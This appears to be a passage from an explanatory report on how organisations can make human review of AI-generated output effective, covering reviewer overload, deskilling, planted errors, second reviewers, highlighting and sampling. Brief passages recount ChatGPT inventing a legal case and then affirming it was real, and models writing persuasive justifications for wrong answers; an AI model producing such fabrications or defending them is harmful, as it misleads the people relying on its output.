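Tate and Yang base their claim that experts leave on organisations they spoke with, where experts reported burnout and high turnover. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports BCG's finding that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the rest. But the group with brain fry included at most about 208 people, and many who say they intend to quit never do. Someone who already dislikes the job may also be more likely to report both fatigue and a wish to leave.

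There is better evidence that inexperienced reviewers pass more errors. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most. They may have trusted the AI more or known less. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 knowledge workers, suggests that both matter. People reported less critical thinking when they were confident in the AI, and more when they were confident in their own ability to do the task.

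Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that experts over-rely on AI too, especially when they work slightly outside their expertise, as when a seasoned developer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An organisation that gives its remaining experts a wider range of work to approve may therefore put them in the position of juniors for part of the day.

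Junior hiring has weakened in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is the pattern Tate and Yang fear, although it also overlaps with a wider slump in technology hiring.

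A fall in the hiring of juniors may take years to cause a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a firm has 40 experts, and each year 10% of them leave and are replaced by four people who have spent ten years learning the job. If the firm halves its intake of juniors today, it will still have 40 experts for the next ten years, and then the number will gradually fall towards 20. If overload instead raises the rate of departures by a third, the number will start falling immediately, towards 30. A firm with plenty of reviewers today could therefore already have caused a shortage in the late 2030s, unless AI has made those reviewers unnecessary by then.

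The juniors who are hired may also learn less from review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers said that reviewing felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. One reviewer felt reduced to "a pass through back to these LLMs", because code authors gave the comments straight to their AI. Developers were divided on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed), so review seems to have kept some of its educational value.

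#### Do experts lose their skill?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their job, and so are least prepared when they are most needed. For AI, they cite developers' complaints about losing touch with the code they must review, research on declining critical thinking, and brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The reduced connectivity could be a warning sign, but people who hand over part of a task would presumably use their brains less for it even if they lost no skill.

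*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies, and compared procedures done without AI before and after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is large for experienced doctors over a few months. However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of it. Another limitation is that the AI marked images rather than writing text.

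Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first argument is persuasive for someone who supervises an agent as it works. It is weaker for the insurer's employee, who evaluates one finished letter at a time, which is more like using a search engine.

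Some reviewers try to protect their skills. One engineer at the Danish company starts each day by coding without AI because "if you don't use it, you lose it". Others attempt a problem themselves before asking AI.

### Who finds the work better?

Many people prefer working with AI, including some who complain about it. In BCG's study, using AI for routine and repetitive tasks was associated with significantly less burnout, but not with less mental fatigue. Burnout is a chronic state that includes negative feelings about work, whereas mental fatigue may pass after a night's rest. A person can therefore be tired at the end of the day and still be glad that AI did the dull tasks.

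Rogelberg reports that people who used up to three AI tools felt more productive, while self-rated productivity dropped sharply among those who used four or more. Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support.

Developers often say that AI saves them time overall, even though it gives them more to check. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points and found a shift towards verification, yet at both points 69% felt they spent less total time on their development tasks. But people are poor judges of this. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI while believing it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the misjudgement is a reason to be careful with any survey about saved time.

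AI can also take over some of the tedious checking. Most of Newman and colleagues' respondents who had used AI for review thought it had helped, and only 4% said it had made their reviews worse. In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as a change's design and purpose. One interviewee expected "much richer higher-level review" once software dealt with the small faults. That depends on whether reviewers can trust the software to handle those faults and have enough time left to consider the design.

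In Denmark, the people happiest with AI had mostly kept the part of the job they were good at. A test engineer liked using it to find gaps in her tests, because she still decided what the tests were for. Architects could build prototypes without waiting for a programmer, and one said it was as if "I suddenly had a developer in my back pocket". But he also complained that AI was taking away "all the fun parts" and called himself a "prompt monkey".

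## Which arrangements make review work better?

Employers can give reviewers more than 96 seconds per letter and avoid punishing them for overturning output. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), is probably the fullest official list of better arrangements. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It covers automated decisions about people, but most of it applies equally well to checking drafts.

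| Arrangement in the checklist | Failure it addresses | Do tests support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The job description states that the reviewer may override | Managers discourage or forbid overturning | No direct test. Polish job centre advisers had this authority and still faced pressure not to use it |
| Reviewers can stop the whole system without reprisal | One fault keeps producing bad output while reviewers reject items one at a time | No direct test |
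| A maximum workload per shift | Reviewers have no time to examine the output | Indirect: people comment less on each change when volume rises |
| Rest periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions | Tired reviewers lose concentration | Indirect: people who oversee AI report more fatigue |
| The organisation records and analyses overrides | Nobody notices a reviewer who overturns for bad reasons | Untested, and compulsory explanations may deter honest overturns |
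| Planted errors | Attention fades when real errors are rare | Indirect: people miss fewer targets when targets are common |
| A second, independent reviewer for serious decisions | One person has a blind spot or a bad day | The arithmetic is favourable if the two make different mistakes |

The lack of direct tests is typical of the field. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on who is accountable for the output of language models. It found that researchers had argued for most proposed safeguards without measuring them, and had often called for human oversight without specifying who should review the output, on what evidence and with what authority.

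A workload limit hardly needs a trial to justify it, because nobody can compare a letter with an insurance policy in 96 seconds. Choosing the limit is harder, and the checklist gives no figure. If a careful check takes ten minutes, one person can do at most 48 in an eight-hour day, so an insurer that sends 300 letters a day needs at least seven reviewers.

The authority to stop the system helps reviewers deal with repeated errors. If the insurer's AI is using an out-of-date table of policy terms, it will repeat the same false promise in letter after letter. A reviewer who can pause the system has to notice the pattern only once, rather than catch and reject every affected letter.

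Recording overrides has a drawback if reviewers must explain their overrides but not their approvals. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, warns that this imbalance can turn an advisory tool into one that in effect makes the decisions. An employer could reduce the imbalance by also asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their approvals.

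### What the override rate can't show

The checklist suggests that management track how often reviewers override the system. This is easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose two departments each review 1,000 drafts and reject 10:

| | Good AI, careful reviewer | Poor AI, nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 8 | 10 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 2 | 0 |
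| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong drafts sent out | 2 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |

The second department sends out 45 times as many errors, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the two departments apart. The second reviewer may even look better, because all of their rejections were correct.

According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures on RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement may mean that review was nominal, or that officials reasonably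 treated an 18% chance of reoffending as high-risk.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. DLA Piper notes that it may point to a badly tuned system, an unsuitable task, poor training or a confusing screen. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be even worse, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting good drafts.

### Planted errors

To measure the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, the employer can insert one realistic mistake into each of several correct drafts and mix these into the reviewer's queue at unpredictable points. The software records what the reviewer does and withdraws every planted draft before it reaches a customer. The reviewer then learns which mistakes they missed.

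Airport security software adds fictional threats to screeners' X-ray images and tells them straight away whether they spotted each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) credits this with keeping screeners alert but gives no figures. Its checklist recommends planting errors for reviewers to catch, but only where this does not harm their performance or affect the public.

Suppose a reviewer finds 35 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If the reviewer also found 70 real errors in the same batch, the batch probably contained about 100 (70 ÷ 0.7), so the reviewer missed about 30. At the ends of the interval, the reviewer would have missed about 16 or 54.

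Fifty planted errors are therefore enough to detect nominal review but not to rank two decent reviewers. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take more than 300. An employer could reach that number sooner by pooling a whole team's results, but it would learn less about each person.

The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the reviewer catches 70% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, they missed another 70 real errors besides the 70 they found. Misspelt names are easy to plant and to find. A fairer test would include missing warnings and plausible false statements, which an expert has to prepare.

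### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. The first misses 40%, and the second misses 40% of those, which leaves 16%.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose a fifth of all errors depend on a recent change to the insurer's policies that neither reviewer knows about. Each can still catch 60% of all errors by finding three-quarters of the others. Together they catch only 75%, and a third reviewer who also didn't know about the change could never raise the total above 80%.

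The second reading also takes time and produces more false overturns. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct drafts and either can block a draft, the pair rejects about 4%. An employer may gain nothing by splitting one reviewer's time between two people instead of paying for more hours. If hurrying lowers each person's catch rate from 60% to below about 37%, the pair catches fewer errors than one unhurried reviewer.

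Two reviewers can work in sequence, with the second checking the first's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. The EDPS considers sequential review suitable where there is time to deliberate, and parallel review better at limiting the influence of the first judgement. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca was in effect the second reader of a trusted colleague's work, and the case shows how little a second reviewer can add in sequence. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, the checklist includes using independent reviewers, recording how often they disagree, and having a procedure for settling disagreements.

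### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

A single reviewer can get some of the same independence by answering before seeing the AI's output. The reviewer reads the case and records an answer, preferably with a reason. The software then shows the AI's output, and the reviewer keeps or changes the recorded answer.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Of the 218 trainees in the main analysis, 72 answered before seeing the AI's advice, 76 saw the advice first, and 70 had no AI. Half the AI's recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and the other half contained a plausible teaching error.

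| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Right plan and reason, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, participants who answered before seeing it did about as well as those who had no AI, while those who saw the advice first did clearly worse.

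Whether answering first improves average accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these figures are right, it gains 16.2 points when the advice is bad and loses 1 point when it is good, so it helps if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. However, the size of the loss is uncertain. Yan's results are compatible with no loss or with a loss of roughly 12 points, and with a 12-point loss, answering first would help only if the AI were wrong more than 40% of the time.

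In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, people were more accurate when they judged a case before seeing the AI's answer, but most of that benefit disappeared once they saw it. The 150 participants, all Spanish adults, judged invented criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong in the last case. In that case, 66.2% of the group that judged first were right before seeing the AI's answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. After the first group saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own, only 43.2% were right, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group.

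Few of these people accepted the AI's answer outright. The scale offered a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and of the 92 who ended up wrong, 67 chose "medium". They seem to have compromised between the evidence and the AI's answer. Yan's trainees had no middle option and had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, which may explain why they kept their own judgment more often.

Medical results are mixed. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first brought no overall advantage. Doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who did not, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which none of three methods of making participants think before accepting advice reduced bias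 in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It still concludes that such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions.

Before opening an AI-drafted letter, the reviewer can read the customer's question and the policy, then note the two or three facts that the reply must contain. This takes less time than writing a full answer first, which makes little sense for a letter because the reviewer would be doing the drafting that the AI was supposed to save. Nobody seems to have tested this method, but it should help most with omissions.

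### Putting the source beside the claim

In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. Displaying the exact policy clause next to the sentence that depends on it often meets this condition, but a paragraph of reasoning seldom does.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants judged details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

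People worked faster with either the paragraphs or the explanation. Those given the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those given the whole article, but those given the explanation accepted more answers and missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so most of the wrong answers came with an argument supporting them. This is a harsh test of explanations, but it resembles asking a chatbot to defend its own draft, as Steven Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real.

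An explanation can also mislead experts. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Retrieved paragraphs can also omit important context. One may confirm that a policy covers storms but leave out the exclusion for floods two pages later. A reviewer who relied on it would make a mistake similar to that of the physicians who trusted citations that only seemed to support a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues found early signs that over-reliance is worse for complicated answers, and they suggest sending people to the full document for those.

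Good links to the underlying data can also keep reviewers from rejecting correct output. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes software that checks each claim in an AI's answer against the data, highlighting supporting data in blue and contradictory data in red. In a crowdsourced experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they could see such a citation than when they had no explanation.

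### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can also direct the reviewer to the sentences most likely to be wrong. A second program compares each sentence of the draft with the source documents and marks any that the sources contradict or do not support, and the reviewer checks those first.

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 people, who answered questions about fictional company documents. Each person used each of four displays 20 times and could open the original documents.

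| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colours plus a short explanation | 86.9% |

Two-colour highlighting cut wrong answers by more than 40%. Adding explanations did not measurably improve results, but participants tended to rank the display with explanations as the most useful. An employer that chooses review software by asking staff which version they like could easily pay for features that do not help.

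The highlighting worked under unusually good conditions. GPT-5 both wrote the answers and looked for the errors, and it flagged all 104 sentences with a planted error, along with 19 correct ones. In normal use, the main danger is an error that isn't highlighted. When Kamei and colleagues swapped the labels in a follow-up test, accuracy was lower.

*SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. The risk is greatest with software that judges doubt by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, the software rates that claim as the least doubtful part of the draft.

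Researchers gave business research staff at the consulting firm Accenture a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, accuracy rose and the work did not take significantly longer.

### Sorting outputs by risk

If reviewers can't read everything properly, software can choose what they read. It usually gives each output a confidence score, sends those below a threshold to a person and releases the rest.

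*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how arbitrary the threshold can be. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. All eight agreed with the human coding between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. But with the same threshold, the share of outputs that would go to a person ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the set-up.

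Agreement between the set-ups was not a safe substitute for human review. All eight gave the same answer on about 900 questions, but that answer differed from the human coding on 191 of them. Even though the human coders may have been wrong on some of the 191, an organisation that sent reviewers only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would have none of them checked.

Sorting by consequences does not rely on the AI's confidence. Suppose 60 of the insurer's 300 daily letters mention what a policy covers, and the other 240 confirm appointments or acknowledge documents. A reviewer who reads only the 60 has eight minutes for each instead of 96 seconds. The method fails if the sorting software files a letter about flood damage under "appointments", so the reviewer should also read a few of the other 240 each day.

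### An AI check before the human one

AI reviewers can find many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The experiment did not count false alarms, which matter a great deal to a reviewer who has to investigate each one.

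How thoroughly an AI checks depends on its instructions. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts with planted defects, with a limit on how many facts it could look up. It caught 32% of the defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it could choose how much to check, it nearly always checked nothing or everything, and it switched at about the point where the trade-off stated in its instructions made checking worthwhile. Knowing that an AI has checked a draft therefore tells a reviewer little unless the employer has specified what the AI must check.

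AI reviewers also share more blind spots with each other than people do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. By this measure, an AI is almost as independent of a human reviewer as another person is, but a second AI adds fewer new criticisms than you would expect from its catch rate.

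The organisers of AAAI-26, a major AI conference, ran AI reviews alongside human ones. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of committee members agreed that the AI found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

When an AI checks drafts first, the human reviewer has fewer errors to find and will probably notice a smaller share of them, particularly if many are omissions. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the AI catches 71% of them, about 15 wrong drafts remain, and the error rate the reviewer faces falls from 5% to about 1.5%. Planting errors in some drafts would show how much the reviewer's attention had slipped. It may also help to hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has finished reading, so that they don't skim the drafts it passed.

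The software company that moved most of its code review to AI shows how easily a first check can become the only one.

### Ben Green's objection

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human review can itself do harm. This challenges the assumption behind all these arrangements that a better-equipped reviewer is the right remedy. The 41 policies he examined relied on people to do things that most research suggests they cannot do reliably, such as noticing an algorithm's mistakes and overriding it only when it is wrong. As a result, he argues, the promise of human review makes a poor system seem safe enough to adopt, and junior staff get the blame for its errors.

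In *State v. Loomis*, one of Green's examples, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

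Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green accepts that better design could help somewhat, and he considers it promising to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the system's. But he thinks even a perfect reviewer would not always be enough, because if a system is unjust when it works correctly, effective review only makes it harder to oppose.

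The EDPS partly agrees. Its checklist says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm "should not be placed into production" until it is fixed, but doesn't define "frequent". If 1% of the insurer's 300 daily letters contain a false promise and well-resourced reviewers catch 70% of them, about 0.9 false promises still go out each day, or some 225 in a year of 250 working days. Correcting the policy data that the AI reads might prevent more of these than improving the review in any way.

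Green's evidence comes mainly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where a reviewer cannot look up the right answer. The first part of his objection is weaker for drafting, because a reviewer can look up facts such as whether a policy covers floods. Frequent editing also does not always mean that a system is unfit, since a writer may rework half of an AI's sentences for style and still save time.

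The second part applies fully to generative AI. An insurer can reassure its customers by announcing that a person approves every letter, whether or not that person has time to read them. Publishing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would make such a claim much harder to abuse. It would not help if the system should not exist at all, because then the only remedy is to refuse to use it.

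### Alternatives to checking every item

#### Proving the system first

Green opposes letting algorithms make government decisions without people. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. Researchers would test the arrangement with ordinary people first and then with practitioners, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before anyone used the system. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

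A company could adopt the experiments without the vote, but they take many hours when errors are rare. If experts check a random sample of letters and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 divided by the number checked. Showing that fewer than 0.5% of letters are wrong therefore means checking about 600 letters and finding no errors, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes each. For 0.1%, it takes 3,000 letters and 500 hours.

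The result also goes out of date. Under the checklist, organisations should reassess their oversight whenever they update the system, and a new model may arrive every few months. Even an unchanged system can give inconsistent answers. When Yorke ran the same set-up five times on the same questions, 5.4% of the questions got a different answer at least once.

#### Limiting output

An insurer with two reviewers could let the AI draft only the 96 letters a day that the reviewers can check properly. Employees would have to write the other 204, customers would have to wait longer, or the insurer would have to hire more staff. The insurer would lose much of the saving that justified the software.

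Limiting what the AI may write is often cheaper. For letters about cover, the insurer could have the AI select from paragraphs that its lawyers have already approved. The AI could still choose the wrong paragraph, but it couldn't invent a promise. The letters would be stiffer, and unusual questions would still need a person. Under Green's framework, likewise, the algorithm's role should be smaller the more a decision calls for individual judgement, while a trustworthy algorithm can handle routine decisions largely by itself.

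#### Reviewing samples

The insurer could also send letters automatically and have a person examine some of them afterwards. The checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate. At 300 letters a day, the person would examine 30 and have 16 minutes for each.

Sampling is good at finding common faults. If an out-of-date policy table spoils 5% of letters, a random sample of 30 letters a day has a 79% chance of including at least one spoiled letter on the first day. If a fault affects 1% of letters, the chance is 26%, so it may take several days to show up. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the error.

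Bad letters harm the people who receive them in the meantime. The EDPS objects that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of a mistake. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people.

Reviewing only a sample of letters works when the insurer can correct a mistake with an apology and a second letter. It works badly for letters about flood cover, because a customer who is wrongly promised cover may decline to buy other insurance and discover the mistake only after a flood.
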